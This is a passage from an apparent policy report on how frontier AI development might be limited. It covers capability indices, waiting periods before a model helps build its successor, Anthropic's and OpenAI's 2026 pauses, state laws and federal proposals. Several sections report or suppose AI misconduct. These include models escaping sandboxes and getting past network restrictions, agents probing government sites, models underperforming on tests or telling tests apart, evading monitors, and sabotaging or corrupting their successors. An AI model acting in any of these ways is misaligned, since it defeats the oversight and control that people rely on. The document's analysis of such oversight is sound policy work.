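where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150.

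On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a = 0.1, a model at 150 should score 50 per cent and one at 160 should score 73 per cent, a difference that is easy to see. A model at 190 should score 98.2 per cent and one at 200 should score 99.3 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, those two models differ by about one question, which is too little to tell them apart.

Real benchmarks stop being useful even sooner. On MMLU, a long-used multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 86.4 per cent and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93 per cent is impossible without cheating, according to Understanding AI. An index avoids this problem only if evaluators keep adding harder tests, and they are struggling to do so. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that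 the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The estimates are too imprecise for a narrow limit. Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8. If the limit were 162, nobody could say with confidence whether that model had crossed it. The range covers about seven months of progress at the average rate between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

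The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Epoch AI found acceleration on every measure except WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task. An index that gave WeirdML V2 a heavy weight would have shown less acceleration for the same models.

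Public benchmarks can also leak into training data, which raises scores without making a model more capable. Private benchmarks avoid this, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic's version of the index uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to the notes *Epoch AI*.

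Companies would gain from low scores under a limit tied to test scores, as they would under the AI Futures Project's compute shares. Models might also underperform without being told to. METR found that models can distinguish alignment tests from capability tests. A model would need some such ability to hide its skills selectively, but the finding does not show that models do so.

The hardest weakness to repair is timing. Evaluators can calculate a full score only after a model's later training, when the company already has the model. A limit based on an index could still prevent the model's release or its use in research, but not its creation.

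### Choosing a measurement for each limit

Direct tests of danger have the same timing problem, but their results are much easier to act on. When the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest test network, the meaning of the result was clear. However, such tests can't cover the unknown abilities that worry Pachocki.

| Measurement | When the developer knows it | What it misses | How a company could game it | Can outsiders compare companies? |
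|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Better methods and data | Use compute to find better methods, then train a smaller model | Yes, if all count the same operations |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining, with forecasts before it | Gains from reinforcement learning and tools | Change the data or test format, or move training to a later stage | Only on the same text, with a correction for tokenizers |
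| Capability index | After later training | Abilities that no benchmark covers | Train the model to underperform, or influence the choice of tests | Yes, on shared tests with some kept secret |
| Direct danger test | After later training, sometimes months later | Dangers that nobody anticipated | Train the model to underperform, or give testers a weaker version | Yes, if one evaluator runs the same test |

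Loss is most useful for deciding whether a training run should continue. Developers can forecast it from smaller runs and check it as training proceeds, so a company could stop before it had a finished model. Compute is known even earlier but is a weaker guide to the result. The index and the danger tests are better evidence for deciding whether a model may help build its successor, because by then the model exists and reinforcement learning has already had its effect. The dispute is partly about which of these decisions to control.

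### Kaplan's combination

Before Kaplan's reply, thezvi had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. IT之家 reports that Kaplan now recommends combining several measures. Developers would use capability benchmarks such as the Epoch index after training, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI accelerates research. External auditors would work inside the companies, and each company would wait before using a new frontier model to develop later ones. oaoage reports that Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

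The two companies disagree less than they appeared to in the exchange. Pachocki had asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements". On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for adjustable limits on superintelligence, defined relative to human abilities, and for proof that safeguards are in place before a developer crosses the next threshold. They presented perplexity as one part of a shared measure, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026).

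A combination of measurements still needs a rule for when they disagree. If the limits were a loss of 0.88 and an AECI of 145, GPT-4.5 would cross only the loss limit and o3 would cross only the AECI limit. Both models would have to stop if crossing either limit were enough, but neither would if a model had to cross both.

The stricter version is safer because a company would have to manipulate every measurement to avoid a limit, but it would also stop more harmless models. If each of five measurements had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, a harmless model would set off at least one of them about 41 per cent of the time. As a compromise, any single crossing could trigger closer inspection and a temporary hold, with a longer restriction only if the inspection confirmed the danger. Companies would also have to agree on the thresholds, because Pachocki gives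 the range of 0.68 to 0.70 only as a forecast of where new abilities may appear. The wait before a new model helps to build later ones is the part of Kaplan's plan that companies could adopt soonest, because it can last a fixed time whatever the scores are.

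## November 2026: Delayed training runs and waiting periods before a model builds its successor

On 30 November, four days before Kaplan recommended such a wait, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not use a new frontier model to improve future ones during the first 14 days after training. He also announced that Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run. OpenAI had halted training of its most capable models in September. No law required either company to stop, and their reasons were quite different.

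### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company did so because it had raised the standards it wanted to meet before starting. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times.

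Much of the preparation is meant to prevent theft. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It has moved dozens of technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security projects, and is now moving more than 100 others. It is also revising its training data and reinforcement learning tasks to improve alignment. Before the company adopts a major new algorithm, staff assess whether it is safe and whether they could still monitor a model trained with it.

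Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay has a provisional end date and a condition for ending, but no test result triggered it, and Anthropic alone decides whether the condition is met.

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays", which also include a hold on the general release of new frontier models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that Anthropic's current products arrived on time, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Both points are fair, because a late training run doesn't reduce this quarter's revenue but may leave the company with an older model to sell next year.

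### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong, and it had already slowed down once that summer. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to run in.

On 20 September another model got past network restrictions during a training exercise. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The company stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Before work could resume, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and attack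 the repaired system themselves to look for other gaps.

The wider pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that the company expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week later. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

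OpenAI's delay comes closer than Anthropic's to a rule that links evidence to limits. A named assumption failed, and the company stopped the activities that relied on it and said in advance what it would check before restarting. Anthropic's delay is much longer, but an outsider could not have predicted it from any published threshold.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay by Altman and Brockman, argues for limits that all frontier developers share. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the essay mentions that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company decided on it without knowing whether others followed comparable standards. The six-day halt probably did OpenAI less competitive harm than Anthropic's six weeks did Anthropic, although it stopped more kinds of work. Fortune (2026) had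 observed in early September that the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

### What outsiders can confirm

Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts.

In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month to improve security for its weights. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did reschedule something. The prospectus does not show how firm the November date was or whether the company could have met it.

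METR's team inside Anthropic could probably check both dates, but Anthropic has not made the end of the delay depend on METR's agreement.

OpenAI had no embedded evaluators during its pause. As thezvi notes, it signed its agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, more than six weeks after training had resumed. METR and Redwood Research had tested the company's internal monitoring earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October they said they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's own statement that it met its two conditions.

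A company could easily make such dates checkable by giving an embedded evaluator the planned start date months in advance and letting the evaluator later publish when the run began. This would confirm the length of a delay but not that the company had given anything up, because a company that expected credit for delays could write down an earlier date than it expected to meet. A condition for starting, such as a promise to wait until an outside team has failed to steal a dummy set of weights, is harder to fake because the original date hardly matters.

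### The 14-day wait

Under a new rule reported by Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any newly trained model that "advances the frontier" in research meant to improve the abilities of later models. During that time, staff may still use the model for work on alignment, security and safety.

Amodei distinguishes the waiting period from a ban on all AI assistance. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). He compares the wait to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to keep the reaction from running away. The wait gives people time to study each model before it helps make the next, and prevents automated research from passing straight from one model to another.

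Amodei proposes a longer wait set by law, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A government agency could extend it substantially, and safety and security work would probably get narrow exceptions, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The power to extend the wait matters because nobody knows yet how long a useful wait is, but it also gives officials a great deal of discretion. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has thought a lot about aligning AI but not about how to align the regulators.

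Two weeks is short compared with the outside investigations of 2026. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring, Transluce's assessment at OpenAI lasts six weeks, and METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. All three would fit into 90 days, but Apollo's four-month assessment would not. The comparison is rough because most of these investigations examined a company's practices rather than a single new model. Still, an evaluator who first sees a model on the day training ends is unlikely to learn much about its hidden faults within two weeks.

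Anthropic can also change the rule at any time. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. That is candid, and sensible for an untried measure. But in February Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause, as Semafor reported, so a government should not count on the company keeping to the 14 days in a close race.

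Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites safety experts who argue that even the proposed law would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. A waiting period cannot do what a ban would, because every model could be used to build its successor once the period ended.

### How many generations a year

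The effect of a wait depends on how long it takes to build a model. Let b be the build time in months and w the wait in months. If a developer cannot begin a model until its predecessor is free to help, then each generation takes b + w months, and the most it can complete in a year is

12 / (b + w)

A wait of 14 days is about 0.46 months. The table gives the maximum number of generations a year for a fast and a slow build:

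| Wait | One-month build | Six-month build |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 |
| 14 days | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| 60 days | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Three months | 3 | 1.3 |
| Nine months | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The best argument for a waiting period is that it restricts a developer more as automation shortens its builds, without anyone having to detect the acceleration or amend the law. If each build takes six months, Anthropic's wait reduces the number of model generations by about 7 per cent. If each build takes one month, the same wait reduces the number by almost a third, and a three-month wait would reduce it by three-quarters. Even if models could build their successors instantly, a three-month wait would allow only four generations a year.

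However, a developer allowed to start only three models a year has a reason to put more improvements into each one. Human researchers can spend the wait choosing those improvements, so three generations under the rule might bring as much progress as five or six without it.

### When older models can help

The formula also assumes that work stops during the wait, but Anthropic's rule doesn't require that. Staff can keep using the previous model, which was good enough to help build the new one.

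Let r be the speed of research with the old model as a fraction of the speed with the new one. During a wait of w months, the developer completes as much work as the new model would have helped it complete in r × w months. As long as the old model does not finish the job first, the total time per generation is

b + w × (1 − r)

If r is 0.8, a six-month build with a three-month wait takes 6.6 months instead of 9. The developer completes 1.8 generations a year, close to the 2 it would complete without the rule. On the same assumption, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays each successor by less than three days, and a 90-day wait delays it by 18 days.

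The change is even larger for fast builds. A one-month build takes 1.25 months with the old model, so the successor is ready long before a three-month wait ends, and the developer could complete nearly 10 generations a year instead of 3. However, it would always be building with a model about three generations behind its best one, so r would probably be well below 0.8. If r were 0.3, each generation would take 3.1 months, and the developer would complete about 4 a year.

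The effect of a waiting period therefore depends mostly on how much better each new model is at research than the one before. Nobody has published that figure, though Anthropic could measure it at its next release by randomly assigning research teams the new model or the old one. If the new model made little difference, the wait would barely slow the company, so the company would have no good reason to refuse a longer one.

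Besides slowing development, a waiting period gives people time to examine a new model before it can influence its successor, which matters if the model secretly wants to do so. If people use the time this way, the benefit doesn't depend on r. It remains even if the older model does all the work in the meantime.

### The nine-month rule

In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer wait as an alternative to its minimum shares of compute. Under this proposal, only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. The group calls nine months its best guess.

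In the simulation, compared with the compute shares, this rule lets AI progress faster at lower levels of capability and more slowly at higher ones, which is closer to the timing the group prefers.

The reason is probably that nine months means little when progress is slow and a great deal when it is fast. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about 10.5 points a year until late 2025, and METR's estimate for Anthropic would make that about 20. If new models arrived in a steady stream, the best permitted helper would trail the best model by about this many points:

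| Minimum age | At 10.5 points a year | At 20 points a year | At 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 90 days | 2.6 | 4.9 | 12 |
| Nine months | 7.9 | 15 | 38 |

For comparison, GPT-4o and o3 are 18 points apart on the index. At Anthropic's recent pace, a nine-month rule would limit research to a model almost 18 points behind the best one, while the 14-day wait would make a difference too small for the index to detect.

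AI Futures Project sees other advantages in the rule. It would delay the first opportunity for a sufficiently capable model to sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, reversing the usual order and giving society earlier notice of what new models can do. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development have little reason to object, because if they are right, companies would lose almost nothing by waiting.

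The group also admits that it has not examined limits on the use of AI in research as deeply as its main recommendations. It ranks the rule below a well-run system of risk estimates, because a fixed age applies equally to safe and treacherous models. The rule would also disrupt companies more today than the argument made to sceptics suggests. A company that relies on recent models for most of its code would immediately have to go back to much weaker ones. A government could avoid this sudden change by starting with a minimum age of one month and adding a month at a time.

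### Six criteria applied to one model

A model's age is the simplest criterion for deciding when it may help build its successor. Other possible criteria are its capability score, how much it speeds up research, whether people can monitor it, whether its developer has a convincing safety case, and how well the developer protects its weights.

Imagine a model that finishes training on 1 March. It scores 168 on a capability index. The thresholds and results below are all invented:

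| Criterion | Rule and result | Model is free on |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 14 days | 15 March |
| Age | 90 days | 30 May |
| Age | Nine months | 1 December |
| Capability score | The limit is 165 in March and rises by 10.5 points a year | Mid-June |
| Research speed-up | Teams using it may work at most 1.5 times as fast as teams using its predecessor; a six-week trial finds 1.8 | No date |
| Monitoring | Monitors must catch 95 of 100 staged sabotage attempts; they catch 88 in March and 96 after improvements | 10 May, when it passes |
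| Safety case | An independent evaluator must accept it; the evaluator rejects the first version and accepts a revision | 20 June, until an assumption fails |
| Security of weights | An outside team must fail to steal them in a 30-day test; it succeeds in March and fails in a second test | 25 April, when the second test ends |

For the same model, the wait could end as early as mid-March or never end. Neither the score nor the speed-up can be the only test, because neither falls as the developer improves its safeguards. AI Futures Project suggests letting a score limit rise over time, as in the table, and thinks a fixed limit would be feasible for a single country only if it were fairly high. Even with a rising limit, the date is very uncertain, because the margin of error on a frontier model's score is about 3 points either way, which here would move the date by more than three months.

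A criterion based on how much a model speeds up research is difficult to test, because some teams have to use the model for research, which is the activity the rule would restrict. A regulator could exempt a small trial and quarantine what it produced, but the developer would know that a larger speed-up meant a longer restriction, and teams that expected this might not try very hard.

Monitoring is a better condition because the developer can improve it and it bears directly on whether a model could corrupt its successor unnoticed. OpenAI wants the first shared capability threshold to depend on this question, according to The Free Press Journal. The test has to be large, because if monitors catch 95 of 100 staged attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 per cent. A model that recognises the staging may also behave differently in a real attempt.

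A safety case can take all of this into account, along with facts about the company that no single test covers. It is also the only criterion in the table under which permission lapses automatically if the argument fails. OpenAI's September pause is a small example, since the company withdrew its own permission when an assumption failed, which an age rule would not have required. However, a safety case requires judgement, and the arguments companies have offered so far are not always complete. thezvi complains that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but does not explain why he believes it can now or how he would notice a change.

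If a model's weights fail the theft test, its developer has good reason to wait before using it to build a successor, because a thief could use the stolen model to build successors without any restrictions. Anthropic applied much the same reasoning to its pretraining run. Passing the test does little to justify trusting the model with research, since a model with well-protected weights may still sabotage its successor.

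A workable rule would probably use several criteria, each for a different purpose. A minimum age could guarantee time for inspection, and its length could depend on the model's score or speed-up. After reaching that age, the model would stay restricted until it passed the monitoring and security tests and an evaluator accepted its safety case. With a 90-day minimum, the hypothetical model would pass both tests before the wait ended, and its restrictions would end on 20 June, when the evaluator accepted its safety case.

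A government could also limit the amount of automated research without choosing among models. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a proposal by California's governor for legal authority to cap the computing power that a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. Under such a cap, a new model could start work on its first day, in limited numbers, without anyone having to decide whether it was ready. But better models would get more done with the same computing power, so the cap would have to fall over time to keep research at a constant pace. Choosing that pace is also difficult. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who hopes people can keep control with the help of AI monitors, does not know a good way to set or apply a cap on the rate of progress.

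### Which models advance the frontier

Whatever the criterion, somebody has to decide which models it covers. In Anthropic's phrase, a model that "advances the frontier", the frontier could be the best model in the industry or the company's own best model. Under the first reading, the wait before building a successor would not apply to a company in third place until it caught up. Under the second, the wait would apply to every real improvement, even at a company that is far behind. Amodei's proposed law would cover a "significantly more capable" model, so somebody would also have to decide what counts as significant.

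A developer could stay below that threshold by improving its models in small steps. If the law applied to gains of 3 points on an index and a company trained four models in a row that each gained 2, none would have to wait, although the last would be 8 points above the starting point. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor. They would also need a separate test for specialised models. A model that was worse than its predecessor at law and medicine but much better at designing training runs might score lower overall, even though a wait would matter most for that model.

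The end of training is hard to date as well. Developers save usable versions of a model while they train it. If the waiting period starts only when training ends, say on 1 March, staff could use a version saved in the last week of February for research both before and during the wait. The restriction therefore has to cover every saved version that outperforms the last cleared model.

Many companies train their models further every few weeks. If every such update restarted a 90-day waiting period, those models would never be cleared. If no update restarted it, a company could give a cleared model most of a restricted model's new abilities by training it on the restricted model's answers. A sensible compromise would restart the waiting period when further training exceeds a set amount of compute or uses any output from a restricted model.

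A developer can also get around a rule that covers only its own models by renting someone else's. AI Futures Project's wording avoids this because it covers any AI that assists the research, whoever trained it.

### What counts as safety work

Anthropic has good reason to exempt safety work from its 14-day waiting period. A new model is often the best tool for finding security flaws, and researchers cannot study its alignment without running it. Kaplan also wants monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor, which they could not do if every monitor had to be nine months old.

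But the exemption covers some of the same activities as the prohibition. Anthropic's list of its work during the six-week delay includes improving pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. The stated aim is alignment, and there is no reason to doubt it, but better data and tasks also make a model more capable. A cleaner set of programming problems, for example, would improve both the honesty and the quality of a model's programming. If Claude rewrote those problems during the delay, an outsider could not tell from the work itself whether Anthropic had kept its rule.

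According to Tech Trenches, Amodei writes that an evaluator could judge where the line falls, but he does not say that anyone checks compliance with the 14-day period, records which jobs used the new model or publishes the record. This is the easiest part of the rule to fix. Anthropic could block the new model by default and allow its use only for projects on a list that METR had seen. METR could then read the list and a sample of the logs instead of classifying every staff request.

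AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. As a middle course, it suggests letting AI assist safety research only within a fixed allowance of compute, and requiring the company to publish the results. A company that relabelled capability research as safety work would then have to share it with its rivals. Testing and monitoring would need a separate exemption, because publishing the details of a monitoring system would help a model evade it.

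### Help through data and code

A restricted model can contribute to its successor even if nobody uses it for capability research during the waiting period. For example, a product team might have the new model solve 50,000 programming problems on 4 March, during a 14-day wait, to test a feature for customers. On 20 March, after the wait has ended, the pretraining team might add those solutions to the next model's training data.

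Regulators would have to bar outputs that a model produces during its waiting period from training data permanently, or at least until the model had passed whatever tests the rule required. A ban that ended with the waiting period would not help much, because a company could stockpile the outputs. Developers could automatically label data and code when a model produces them, and evaluators could search the next training set for the labels. AI Futures Project paired its compute shares with bans on training on customer data and on buying AI-generated data, which would close two similar loopholes.

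Code written by a restricted model can help build its successor to varying degrees. If the model makes the company's general file storage 10 per cent faster, the next training run benefits slightly, as does the rest of the company. Banning all such work would amount to banning use of the model inside the company. The rule could instead bar the model from working on particular systems, such as the software that trains models, runs research experiments or grades reinforcement learning tasks. The model could still make an urgent security repair to one of these systems if a person reviewed the change and an evaluator received a copy.

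A researcher who discusses a failed experiment with the new model on the second day, for an exempt safety project, may think of a better training method on the third and write it up without help, and no log would connect the method to the conversation. This kind of leak is tolerable while people supply most of the ideas, since one conversation helps far less than thousands of agents running experiments. It would matter more if the model's suggestions became the main source of new methods. Apollo Research has called on the government to obtain regular reports on how much of the research loop AI companies have automated, and those reports would give the first sign of that change.

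## The position in December 2026: Who could impose limits, and what foreign rivals would do

Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training voluntarily in 2026. No American official has a clear legal power to stop a training run because of a test result, or to keep a company from using a model in its own research. Three states regulate frontier developers, and several proposals would give a federal agency some or all of the power that officials now lack. A common objection to using such power is that China would take the lead.

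### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, but lets the company choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how to respond when a model reaches them. The framework must describe how the company sets those thresholds, what protections it applies, and how it reviews those protections before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house.

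The act doesn't let the state order a halt, so a test result can halt training in California only if the company has promised in its framework to stop. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But only companies with annual revenue above $500 million count as large, so that maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The company can also rewrite the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

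The act does not require developers to report some alarming test results as incidents. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, the developer has 15 days to tell the state. The same behaviour does not count as an incident if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on whistleblowers, news reports and the attorney general's suspicions.

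New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An amendment in March cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. No test result triggers a halt under the act either. A new office in the state's financial regulator can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, but a rule that stopped training at a certain test score would probably go well beyond implementing a disclosure law.

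Illinois's SB 315 passed the state's House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It also takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says these will normally be due every three months. The law's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit will check whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. An auditor could report that a company had ignored its own threshold, but has no duty to assess whether the threshold was too high.

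According to Carahsoft, the maximum penalties in Illinois are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The duties LegiScan lists are to publish, report and submit to audits, none of which would stop a training run or the internal use of a model.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because the large developers operate in all three states. Regulators will learn more about what companies do under these laws, but the companies will still decide whether to continue.

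### The two company plans of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal legislation eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI's plan would have the government's evaluation body, CAISI, test frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release under this plan, whatever it found, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a test result.

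The plan also never defines "severe risk", though its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the phrase. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop one later with the companies it evaluates. Khan compares this to a 2022 law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents count.

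OpenAI also wants federal law to override the state laws. Khan's main worry is the timing. Congress can cancel SB 53 in a day, but CAISI may need years to develop the tests meant to replace it, and until then developers would be subject to neither.

Anthropic (2026) went further and set out ways for the government to block a model. Its framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would read each developer's unredacted risk report, examine its best models and publish an assessment.

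In the version with a government agency, the agency could act in four situations:

- The company has not completed the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards.

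The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

Treating poor access as a violation is a good idea, but the list doesn't cover cases where evaluators are unsure. An evaluator with full access might conclude, as METR did in October, that the risk was probably low but the company's argument was inadequate. None of the four conditions would then apply, and the company could deploy its next, more capable model.

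The framework's power to block covers deployment. A court might extend a ban to the company's own use of a model, since Anthropic uses the phrase "internal deployment" elsewhere in the document, but nothing in the text would stop a training run.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside the framework, Amodei compared the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. He wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that doesn't meet high safety standards. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The comparison works less well for development because, unlike an aircraft, a model can help design its successor before it is released. Amodei allowed that stricter measures might be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material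 more than aircraft.

### An agency that can stop training

Five months later, Amodei proposed that officials also have power over training and internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that under his proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and officials could follow clear procedures to block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.

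Amodei also wants capability thresholds, and according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers them to caps on compute. He suggests no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency, such as CAISI, would set. Officials could stop the training or deployment of any model that exceeded a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

To block a run in advance, the agency must rely on a forecast. Suppose it sets a threshold of 170 on a capability index, and a company that has not met the matching safety standard wants to start training. The company's best model scores 165, and it forecasts 172 for the next, with a standard error of 4 points. The chance that the new model will exceed 170 is about 69 per cent, so an agency that blocked any run more likely than not to exceed the threshold would block this one. If the agency tolerated only a 10 per cent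 chance, it would have to block every run with a forecast above about 165, so the company could not train any model it expected to score higher than its current best.

The agency would depend less on forecasts if it let the run begin and then tested saved versions of the model at agreed points. It could also monitor pretraining loss throughout the run. Both methods require evaluators inside the company who have the authority to stop the run or can directly contact someone who does.

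| Law or proposal | Who decides | Can it block release? | Can it block internal use? | Can it block training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | The developer | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | The developer, after a test by CAISI | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | An agency or a court, mainly on evaluators' findings | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Amodei, November 2026 | An agency, with tests by government or licensed third parties | Yes | Yes | Yes |

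thezvi supports Amodei's principles but doubts that risk assessments and tests would have much force. Anthropic already has one framework to satisfy SB 53 and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its actual decisions. A less cooperative company could submit a report that met every formal requirement and revealed little. The agency would therefore need the power to reject a weak report, as well as the power to act on an alarming one.

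### What Congress could pass

Any of these plans would need an act of Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. A contested bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so supporters would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House even if every Democrat voted to override.

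Wiblin expects more success with measures that both parties already like, and with provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass. One of the popular measures could limit training: Wiblin suggests that Congress require American companies to protect their model weights from theft before they train more powerful models. He considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing those weights. An outside team could test whether a company had met the condition, and legislators would not have to agree on a capability score.

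A stricter bill from Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams. It would face the same veto.

### Powers a president already has

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. A commenter on its post replied that no federal statute mentions training runs, capability caps or the division of compute. The commenter thought a president would probably have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act, and that both are poorly suited to the purpose.

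The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict transactions that involve foreign interests during a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. The ruling suggests that judges will resist new and sweeping uses of the act. Using it to restrict an American company's training run in an American data centre would be even more surprising than using it to tax imports.

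The Defense Production Act lets a president direct materials and services towards national defence. Congress wrote it to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less would reverse its purpose. In 2023 President Biden used the act to make companies report large training runs and safety tests. That is a better precedent for collecting test results than for stopping a company because of them.

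Export controls are the most recently used way to impose limits. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with them. Such controls restrict access by foreign customers and often by foreign employees, which can make a release impractical, but American engineers could still use the model to build its successor.

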